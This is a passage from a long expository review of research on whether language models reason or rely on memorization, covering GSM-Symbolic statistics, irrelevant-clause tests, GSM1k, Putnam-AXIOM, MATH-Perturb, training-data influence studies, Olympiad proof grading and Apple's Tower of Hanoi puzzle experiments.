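Among 50 scores that vary in this way, the best and worst are on average about 4.5 standard deviations, or 18 points, apart. Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79.1%, had a gap of a little over 12 points. By this calculation, its scores varied less than expected from chance alone.

The scores varied less than the formula predicts because all 50 tests use the same 100 templates. The formula assumes that every question is equally difficult for the model, but some templates are easy in every version and others are always hard. Templates that the model always solves or always fails add nothing to the variation. If question *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ of being solved, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the questions. A model that always solves 70 of the templates and has a one-in-three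 chance on each of the other 30 still averages 80%, but its standard deviation is √(30 × ⅓ × ⅔), about 2.6 points, and the expected gap between its best and worst scores is under 12 points. The Apple team reported a standard deviation of 2.99 for Gemma2-9B, which implies a gap of about 13.5 points. The gap of over 12 points is therefore ordinary for a model that is reliable on most templates and unreliable on some. Ivanova and colleagues also thought the shared templates were the likely reason the scores varied less than their own calculation predicted.

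They made a similar point about the longer questions, where the Apple team had taken the growing variation in scores as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. Scores vary more near 50% than near 100% anyway, with a standard deviation of 5 points at 50% and 2.2 at 95%, so any model whose accuracy falls from a high starting point will also have more variable scores.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the calculation missed their point. They argued that someone who truly understands a question gets every version right and someone who doesn't gets every version wrong, so an ideal reasoner's score would not vary at all. They also added an analysis of questions in which only the names had changed. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed the renamed version of a question it had solved, and harder arithmetic can't be the reason, since the numbers were the same.

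That reply is fair, because the chance calculation describes what an unreliable solver's scores look like and doesn't make the unreliability harmless. But the variation is little evidence of what causes the unreliability. Scores would vary for a solver that reasons and sometimes slips, and also for one that matches patterns and sometimes picks the wrong one. The Apple team conceded that people also make mistakes on such questions. They believed the number of these mistakes was extremely small, but they did not test anyone.

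### Whether scores fell at all

Besides varying between tests, scores were lower on average on the new versions than on the originals. Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's score on the originals with its average on the new versions, and counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model), one did significantly better (Llama3-8b), and 21 showed no significant difference.

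Two of those four results probably come from mistakes in the Apple paper's table. For five pairs of models, each a base model and the version trained to follow instructions, the table gives both models the same GSM-Symbolic average and standard deviation. Gemma-7b solved 50% of the original problems and its instruction-tuned version 33%, yet the table gives both 25.6 ± 3.25 on the new versions. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version solved 61% and 74% of the originals, and the table gives both 74.6 ± 2.94. Different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal place by chance, so someone may have copied one row into the other.

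The statistical test also treated each question as independent, which makes real drops harder to detect. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the original questions, 7.9 points above its average on the new versions. If the questions were independent, that difference would be 1.9 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Using the model's actual standard deviation over the 50 tests, 2.99 points, the difference is 2.6 standard deviations, and fewer than one test in 200 would score that high by chance. The shared questions therefore make the gap between the best and worst tests look less remarkable and the drop from the original questions look more remarkable.

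Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 21 open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. These included Gemma2-9B but not Gemma-7b, whose drop had looked the largest.

Nearly all the models scored higher on the original problems, which is some evidence of a real difference. But the 25 models are not 25 separate pieces of evidence, because many are versions of one another and all were tested on the same 100 originals. When Ivanova and colleagues kept only one model per family, the overall drop was barely significant if they chose the largest model of each (*p* = 0.047, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) and not significant if they chose the smallest (*p* = 0.078).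 The Apple team accepted that its results were not significant under its critics' assumptions, and left readers to decide which assumptions were better. A small average drop among open models of 2024 seems likely. Whether failures of reasoning caused it depends on what else changed along with the numbers.

### Whether the new numbers were harder

The template for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200. The original question had a total of 62 and 14 balls, so the template cannot produce it. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this and measured how often two small models made addition mistakes as numbers grew. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three operations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the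 model's whole 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than a point. They had only one template and extrapolated from it.

The Apple team had considered the objection and judged that the numbers hadn't grown enough to matter. In their appendix, they found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But at those rates, a solution with four equations has a 95.7% chance of containing no arithmetic mistakes on GSM8K and a 93.4% chance on GSM-Symbolic, a difference of 2.3 points. Arithmetic might therefore explain somewhat over a quarter of Gemma2-9B's 7.9-point drop. It would explain a smaller share of the much larger drop on questions with two extra clauses, where 97.1% of the equations were still correct.

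Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift toward larger ones in GSM-Symbolic. When their statistical analysis accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. They also tried four new formats for the worked examples, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the new formats.

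The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop persisted when the prompt asked for solutions in plain words but vanished when it asked for Python, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the size of the numbers explained little, and the re-evaluation team could find no explanation other than that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data. The Apple team had proposed this explanation for all 25 models, but the evidence supports it for about two. The re-evaluation covered no model above 27 billion parameters and none newer than the original study, and a drop that is no longer statistically significant may still exist.

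### Whether the extra clauses were irrelevant

None of these objections applies to GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it, and called this the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning and pattern matching. The objection to GSM-NoOp is that people usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader who is told that five kiwis were small may wonder whether the speaker means to leave them out.

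Some of the published examples are more open to this objection than others. In the inflation problem, the question is what Liam should pay now, so last year's prices are clearly irrelevant and o1-preview's answer is a mistake. The kiwi problem is nearly as clear, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. But in another problem, the task is to find how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-mini and o1-preview both subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. Because the comparison is conditional on the donation, a careful person might do the same.

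*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much models' scores fall when irrelevant clauses are added to mathematics problems. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. They gave these to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and found almost the same drop as in 2024. They then had GPT-5.5 sort the clauses into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant, and it classified only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. On those 117, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from no loss.

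GPT-4o matters most here because the experimenters used a version that was current when the Apple paper came out. GPT-4o had lost about 32 points on Apple's clauses. A drop of three or four points could easily go undetected in a sample of 117 questions, but a drop of 30 could not. So GPT-4o's large loss in 2024 depended on the kind of clause and was not a general inability to ignore irrelevant numbers.

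It is less clear whether the clauses that caused trouble were really ambiguous, because a language model made that judgment. If models share a habit of treating every number as an instruction, a model sorting the clauses would tend to label the troublesome ones as ambiguous and keep those that models handle well. The examples in the post give some grounds for this worry. One rejected clause, in which three of a basketball player's shots were reclassified as two-pointers, does change his points and should never have been in the set. But in another, an item was on sale for €12 last month, which most readers would ignore in a question about today's price. Claude Opus 4.6 also sorted the clauses and kept 36% of them, against GPT-5.5's 12%, so the two models often disagreed about what was ambiguous. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which strengthens the result,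 but Opus had written the clauses and was one of the models under test.

Neither the Apple team nor the LessWrong experimenters gave the same questions to a panel of people, which could have settled the matter. The Apple paper appeals to what a grade-school student with real understanding would do, but actual pupils have done worse. In a French classroom experiment from around 1980, researchers told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age.

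That experiment supports both sides to some degree. Teachers thought the answers showed that the children had stopped thinking about the situation and were just doing sums, which is close to what the Apple team said about the models. But nobody concluded that the children were incapable of reasoning. They had learned from school exercises that every number in a problem has a use. The same habit can be learned from GSM8K, whose questions contain little besides what the solver needs. Such a habit can be unlearned, or suppressed by a warning. Ivanova and colleagues suggested telling the models that some of the information might be irrelevant, a simple experiment that would help to distinguish a bad habit from a missing ability. The comparison has limits, because the children were young and the captain's age problem has no answer, whereas o1-preview had to ignore one clause in an otherwise ordinary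 problem.

### Newer models on reworded problems

Rewording still costs most models a little. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) compares accuracy on mathematics problems before and after changes of wording, and includes these results, in percent:

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 81.5 | 78.5 |
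| Claude Opus | 75.4 | 72.1 |
| Phi-4 | 48.3 | 48.6 |

Phi-4-reasoning scored 33 points higher than Phi-4 on the original problems and 30 points higher on the reworded ones, so about nine-tenths of the improvement from reasoning training carried over to the wording that critics would regard as the fairer test. Phi-4-reasoning lost 3 points when the wording changed and Phi-4 lost none, so comparing only the drops could make the reasoning version seem more dependent on familiar wording.

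Benchmark designers also keep looking for harder rewordings. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites GSM8K problems more freely than GSM-Symbolic does, on the grounds that the original questions now appear in many training mixtures. Its opening example gives several versions of one problem to models including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B, five times each, and the models fail more often on the new versions than on GSM-Symbolic's. A single chosen example is weak evidence about how often GPT-5 fails, but it illustrates how critics can keep altering the problems.

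The fairest reading of the 2024 results is that small models relied somewhat on familiar problems and that nearly all models were too ready to use every number they were given. Neither finding showed that the models could not reason, and o1-preview's scores of 92.7% to 96.0% on every test except the one that added irrelevant clauses were already hard to reconcile with that claim. Templates can only indirectly test the separate suspicion that high GSM8K scores came from memorized answers, because changing the numbers in a question leaves its solution method intact. Researchers were by then writing entirely new problems, such as the GSM1k collection, to test for memorization more directly.

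## 2024–2025: Tests for memorized answers

Many critics suspected that language models owed much of their scores to similar questions seen in training. In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) argued that material from many public tests soon ends up in training data. He added that even a model that has not seen the answers can learn the regularities of a particular test and improve on it without improving at anything else. Developers also choose designs and training methods that raise scores on well-known tests, he wrote, which makes the scores less informative. Among his examples was GPT-4's accuracy on physics questions, which fell from 65% on public questions to 26% on newly generated ones.

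Fodor concluded that such scores do not reliably indicate general ability. He extended the argument to reasoning models, which he said appeared to be "matching and mimicking reasoning steps" from their training data.

"Memorization" can mean different things in this argument. In one problem from MATH, a collection of American high school competition problems, three of the ten people sitting around a round table are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 groups of three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. A model may have stored this answer, or it may have stored the method of dividing the number of seats by the number of possible groups. It may also have learned a general procedure, which is to count the outcomes that meet the conditions, whatever they are, and divide by the total number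 of outcomes.

A model would fail differently in each case. With 12 people at the table, the stored answer is wrong, but the stored method gives the right one, 12/220 or 3/55. Now suppose there are ten people again, but the three speak in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The stored method still gives 1/12, while the general procedure gives the correct answer, 20 suitable orderings out of 720, or 1/36. A model that learned the general procedure from its training data has not memorized it in the critics' sense, any more than a pupil who learns long division from a textbook has.

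### New school problems

Memorized answers do not help a model solve unpublished problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI therefore paid people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K, and kept them private. They called the collection GSM1k. The team barred the writers from using language models and asked them to match GSM8K's mix of solution lengths. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team dropped another 170 to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, which avoids one of the main objections to GSM-Symbolic.

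The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the team had people try both. Workers shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

The team tested more than 60 models, and these are some of the results, in percent:

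| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |

The largest drop was 8 points, for the small model Yi-6B-Chat. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, as did the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser extent. The strongest models' scores hardly changed.

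These gaps give a rough upper limit on how much memorized answers contributed to the scores. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of a set of problems it could not have seen. Every model that had solved at least a fifth of the old problems kept at least four-fifths of its score on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even the models most dependent on GSM8K could reason about new school problems, though less well than their published scores suggested.

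The team offered two explanations for the strong models' results. Either those models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers had kept the test out of the training data more carefully. The team favored the first because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seemed unlikely that the company had protected only its largest model. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it comes from one company's models.

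The size of the drops also depended on the prompt. The team repeated the test with different worked examples and a different answer format. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from half a point to 3.5. DeepSeek's small mathematics model solved 18.7% of the GSM8K problems with one prompt and 76.0% with the other. The general pattern across model families held, but differences of two or three points for a single model are not very reliable.

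Leaked test questions explain only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned them higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was modest (0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match). The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K questions in their training data, yet those models had almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the test questions an especially high probability. It was trained using a second model that scored each step of a solution. The team suspected that this scoring had passed on GSM8K's typical chains of steps without the questions themselves.

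### Changing the numbers, then the method

Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, used much harder problems. They collected 522 from the Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates, and wrote programs that generate variations of 100 of them. One problem, from 2011, is to count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. The variation renames the variables and replaces 2011 with 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. The same argument solves both, since the answer for an upper limit of *N* is 5*N* − 2. These variations can therefore reveal that a model memorized an answer, but a model that memorized the method could still solve them.

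OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the original problems, GPT-4o solved 19.4%, and most of the other models solved less than 12%. On the variations, o1-preview's accuracy fell by 19.6 points according to the paper's abstract, and by 17% according to its results section. The team also gives the relative decrease as 46.8%, but they calculated it by dividing 19.6 by o1-preview's score on all 522 original problems, most of which have no variation. The other models also scored lower on the variations than on the originals, ten of them by a clear margin.

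The team attributed the drop to memorization of the original problems. Memorization probably explains some of it, since the Putnam problems and their solutions have been public for decades. But 63 of the 100 variations changed only the wording and variable names, so a memorized answer would still have been correct. A model that failed those either did not recognize the problem or had never memorized the answer, and neither failure fits a simple account in which models look up answers.

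Gulati and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a model by training it on the original problems until it stopped improving. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variations. The final 47-point gap is what memorized answers would be expected to produce. But the variation score nearly tripled, and the results don't show whether the model had learned methods or was repeating the answers that the 63 reworded problems share with their originals.

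Testing for stored methods requires a problem that looks like a known one but needs a different solution. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 doctoral students write such problems. They started from 279 of the hardest questions in MATH and made two small edits to each, both of which changed the answer. After the simple edit, the original method still worked. After the hard edit it did not, as in the version of the round-table problem with ordered speakers. The models could not use a code interpreter, because a program that tries every possibility would have solved many of the problems. Their scores, in percent, were:

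| Model | Original | Old method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The bottom row shows how a model with many memorized answers behaves. MATH has two public parts, one for training and one for testing. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the training problems and 5.2% of the test problems. After the simple edit, it solved between 7% and 8% of each. The strongest models did not show this pattern. The two o1 models did as well after the simple edit as before it, which is good evidence that their MATH scores did not come from memorized answers.

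All the models did much worse after the hard edit, but that alone is weak evidence that they relied on memorized methods, because the edit made the problems harder. The students raised the degree of polynomials, made numbers too large to check by hand and removed symmetries that had made problems easy. Even a solver with a perfectly general procedure would lose points on the edited problems.

The errors are better evidence. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions by o1-mini to problems whose easier version it had solved, and judged that memorization had caused 40% of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure was 25%. In the round-table problem, Claude correctly noted that the speakers had an order, but then reduced the condition to three people sitting together and gave the original problem's answer, 1/12. Another problem asked for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, but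 o1-mini gave both solutions. The original problem had asked for all solutions. When the team repeated these two problems 20 times each, Claude was right in half the attempts and o1-mini in three-quarters, so both models could sometimes solve the problems as written.

The team expected errors caused by memorization to become the next bottleneck for reasoning models, but by its own figures they were not yet a large one. o1-mini failed 21.5% of the hard edits, and the team estimated from only eight solutions that memorization caused 40% of those failures, or about 9% of all the hard edits. o1-mini solved more than three-quarters of the hard edits, which the students had designed to defeat the original method. It must have found another method for these, and memorized methods can explain that success only if the model can also tell which one fits.

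Tests with a worked example support the same conclusion. When the team showed the large commercial models the original problem and its solution before the hard edit, the models solved some problems they had previously missed, equal to 24% to 40% of their earlier errors. They also failed some problems they had previously solved, equal to 18% to 40% of those errors. The example both helped and misled the models, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

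### Tracing answers to the training data

Accuracy on altered problems is indirect evidence of what a model has stored. Two studies from late 2024 investigated this by looking at training.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that they are the same kind. Then Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knight, both are knights. Changing one word gives a new puzzle of the same difficulty, and a program can generate as many puzzles as a researcher needs.

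The researchers trained models on such puzzles and scored their memorization as

accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change).

A model that solves every training puzzle and 70% of the slightly altered versions gets a memorization score of 0.3. A model that solves few training puzzles gets a low score however fragile it is, because the score also depends on how many it solves. After training, the models were nearly perfect on the puzzles they had seen but failed many slightly altered versions, so their memorization scores were high. The same training also made them better at puzzles they had never seen. The models were storing answers and learning a procedure at the same time, so evidence of memorization did not show that they had learned nothing else.

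Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which training documents a model relies on when it answers. They studied two models by the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Removing a document and training the model again would give a direct answer, but that is far too expensive, so they estimated the effect. The influence of a document *x* on an answer is approximately

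−∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*),

where *f* is the log-probability the model gives the answer, *L*(*x*) is its prediction error on the document, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the model's parameters. A large positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

The team ranked 5 million documents in this way for 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or the solution to a simple equation. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one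 slope question also tended to influence the others, although the questions used different numbers. The most influential documents for these questions often contained a formula or code for calculating a slope.

These results are evidence that the models weren't relying on stored answers and, for these tasks, used something at least as general as a stored method. The team called it procedural knowledge and said that it was "unlike retrieval". However, the researchers chose three simple tasks that the models already did reliably. They found shared influence between questions of the same type, which would be expected from either a stored recipe for slopes or a deeper grasp of algebra. The influence values are also estimates that leave out part of the network, although in a smaller-scale check, retraining without highly ranked documents hurt accuracy more than retraining without random ones.

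Ruis and colleagues' results count against Kambhampati's hypothesis that language models do approximate retrieval, unless retrieval includes adapting a known method. GPT-4's results on base-9 addition are ambiguous in the same way.

### Proofs written within hours of the contest

Contest questions are difficult and, on the day they appear, too new to be in a model's training data. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested the leading reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The contest asks high school students for complete proofs of six problems. The models already did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that check only a final number, so a poor result here would suggest that final answers alone had not revealed weaknesses in their reasoning.

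Four judges, all former members of national Olympiad teams or finalists for them, did the grading. Each problem was worth seven points, and two judges marked every solution separately against a scheme they had agreed on beforehand, with partial credit for real progress. Each model tried every problem four times. The averages, out of 42 points, were:

| Model | Points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 |
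| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini Flash Thinking | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 |
| QwQ | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 |

The four best models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Of the 168 solutions written by the other seven models, one received full marks. Petrov and colleagues graded the top four and Grok 3 after the first round, when the judges could partly tell which model had written each solution. According to the team, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the top four available before the problems became public, so contamination of the training data could have helped the other three.

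Many of the errors look like habits learned in training, where the reward usually depends on a final answer. The models treated essential steps as trivial, or generalized from a few small cases without proof, which often works when only the answer counts. In one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, but then gave only 2 as its answer, apparently treating the problem as one that required a single number. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. Three models that the team tested as graders also gave scores that were too high, by a factor of about 22 in the worst case.

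The result is strong evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could rarely write a rigorous Olympiad proof. It is weaker evidence that they relied on memorization. The models had no stored answers to these problems, but the problems were also harder than those in the answer-only contests, and a model can be good at finding answers but bad at justifying them without having memorized either. Gulati and colleagues had seen the same weakness in o1-preview's Putnam solutions, which mostly took the right approach but made claims without proof. Petrov and colleagues suggested that existing training methods might be insufficient for work that needs detailed logical precision.

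About four months later, in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced results that contradicted that suggestion. Each said its system had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is also a contest of six proof problems marked out of 42. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, solved five problems for 35 points, and failed on the sixth problem. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions. OpenAI's result lacks that official check, but three former medalists graded its solutions independently and had to agree on the marks.

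The comparison with the American contest is not exact, because the companies entered unreleased systems, while Petrov and colleagues had tested publicly available models in single attempts. But the July problems were also new, and official graders accepted Google's proofs. This rules out memorized answers and largely answers the complaint that models only guess a final number. It is harder to tell whether the systems had memorized methods. Olympiad problems draw on well-known techniques, which human contestants spend years learning by practicing on old problems. The contest mostly tests whether they can choose, adapt and combine these techniques into a valid proof. The medals did not change Marcus's overall view, since in 2026 he still counted reasoning among the core problems of language models.

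### Problems without published answers

Fodor wrote that nobody should take OpenAI's claims about its reasoning models at face value until others had verified them on novel problems. He also raised two objections to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for it and mostly kept private. First, OpenAI had helped fund it and held at least some of the solutions. Second, because every answer is a number or something similar, a model might reach it through "complex but superficial heuristics".

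Neither objection applies to open research problems such as the unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. No solution existed that could have leaked, and the result was a proof rather than a number.

Memorized answers therefore no longer explain what the strongest models can do, and the GSM1k results suggest they never explained most of those models' performance on school mathematics. They do explain part of many smaller models' scores on public tests, sometimes a large part, as with MetaMath-13B.

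The claim that models apply stored methods holds up better, but only as a description of certain errors. Strong models of 2025 sometimes applied a familiar solution to a problem it did not fit, and a single new proof does not show that their successors have stopped. As an explanation of success, the claim has become hard to distinguish from the view that models reason. A critic who says that a model solved an open problem by combining stored methods has to allow combinations that no one had written down, and the claim then no longer identifies an ability that mathematicians have and the model lacks. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) still summarizes earlier work as showing that language models solve problems only "through a complex pattern matching". Like approximate retrieval, that description is compatible with almost any score until critics say which problems a model could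 not solve that way.

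## June 2025: Apple's puzzle experiments and the reported collapse

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple, four of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested models on puzzles that grow longer while their rules stay the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leading reasoning models solved small versions of four puzzles and failed completely on larger ones. An *accuracy collapse* is a fall in accuracy to about zero once a puzzle passes a certain size.

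The finding supports the version of the robustness claim that concerns length. The paper's title and some of its conclusions went further, to the process and missing-ingredient claims, and the public argument was mostly about those.

### Why the team gave up on mathematics tests

Reasoning models might beat ordinary ones because they have seen more of the well-known tests in training, because they spend more computation on each question, or because reinforcement learning has improved their reasoning. To isolate the effect of computation, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it is built on.

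The team gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens. An ordinary model writes less per attempt, so it can make more attempts, and the team counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. For example, a model with a 40% chance on each try has a 1 − 0.6^5 = 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

On 500 problems from MATH, the two kinds of model scored about the same. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, and their lead grew on the 2025 examination. The lead may have grown because the newer problems were harder, so that reasoning helped more, or because they had leaked less into the training data. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggested that the newer examination was easier, yet the models did worse on it. The team took this as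 a possible sign of contamination but could not settle the question, because researchers cannot vary the difficulty of a published examination.

A program can generate a puzzle of any size, the prompt can state all the rules, and a simulator can check every move instead of only the final answer. The simulator can also check the partial solutions that a model tries out in its reasoning trace.

### The four puzzles

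The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to the third peg. A player moves one disk at a time, takes only the top disk from a peg, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.

With three disks, numbered from 1 for the smallest, the shortest solution takes seven moves:

1. Disk 1 goes to the third peg.
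2. Disk 2 goes to the middle peg.
3. Disk 1 goes on top of disk 2.
4. Disk 3 goes to the third peg.
5. Disk 1 goes back to the first peg.
6. Disk 2 goes on top of disk 3.
7. Disk 1 goes on top of disk 2.

The first three moves shift the two smaller disks out of the way, the fourth moves the largest, and the last three put the smaller ones back on top of it. The same plan works for any number of disks. If *M*(*N*) is the number of moves for *N* disks, then *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, *M*(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

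In Checker Jumping, *N* red checkers and *N* blue ones face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the two colors must swap places. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other color, but it cannot move backward. Each of the 2*N* checkers ends up *N* + 1 spaces from where it started, for a total of 2*N*(*N* + 1) spaces. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes *N*² jumps of two spaces each. Slides of one space each cover the remaining 2*N* spaces, so the total is *N*² + 2*N* moves, or (*N* + 1)² − 1.

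In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs and three people when there are more, and it cannot cross empty. The team's version of Blocks World, the stacking problem from PlanBench, starts with two stacks of blocks, which must be combined into a single stack that alternates between them, using one spare position.

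| Puzzle | What *N* counts | Fewest moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^*N* − 1 | 10 disks: 1,023 |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each color | (*N* + 1)² − 1 | 10 of each: 120 |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | grows roughly in line with *N* | 3 pairs: 11 |
| Blocks World | blocks | grows roughly in line with *N* | 4 blocks: 7 |

The models had no tools, and every prompt told them to write out the complete list of moves. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping the solution did not have to be the shortest. Besides the two pairs, the team tested OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium and high settings and a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model made 25 attempts at each size. A model that succeeds 10% of the time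 would fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time, so a reported accuracy of zero doesn't rule out occasional success. It does rule out frequent success, which is enough for the main results.

### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles. The team stressed that reasoning models only delayed the collapse.

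Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Citing the paper's charts, Marcus wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that it succeeded less than 80% of the time with seven disks, or 127 moves, and could hardly ever solve eight. He added that o3-mini at its high setting did no better. In River Crossing, Claude failed with as few as three pairs. Neither Claude nor DeepSeek's models solved any puzzle with more than 15 disks or 40 blocks, with or without thinking.

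These numbers are good evidence for a claim about performance, that the models of early 2025 could not write out long solutions to these puzzles under these conditions. An eight-disk solution is about twice as long as a seven-disk one, so at a constant error rate per move, a model that solved 80% of its seven-disk attempts would solve about 64% at eight disks, and one that solved 60% would still solve 36%. Claude's accuracy fell much further than ordinary slips would explain, so its attempts at eight disks must have gone wrong in a different way from those at seven. The scores don't show whether it lost track of the puzzle, ran short of room for its output or stopped early with room to spare.

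On puzzles of medium difficulty, a reasoning model beat its ordinary counterpart when both used the same number of tokens, so its advantage did not come only from writing more. This counts in favor of long chains of thought, and it fits badly with the title "The Illusion of Thinking."

### Fewer thinking tokens on harder puzzles

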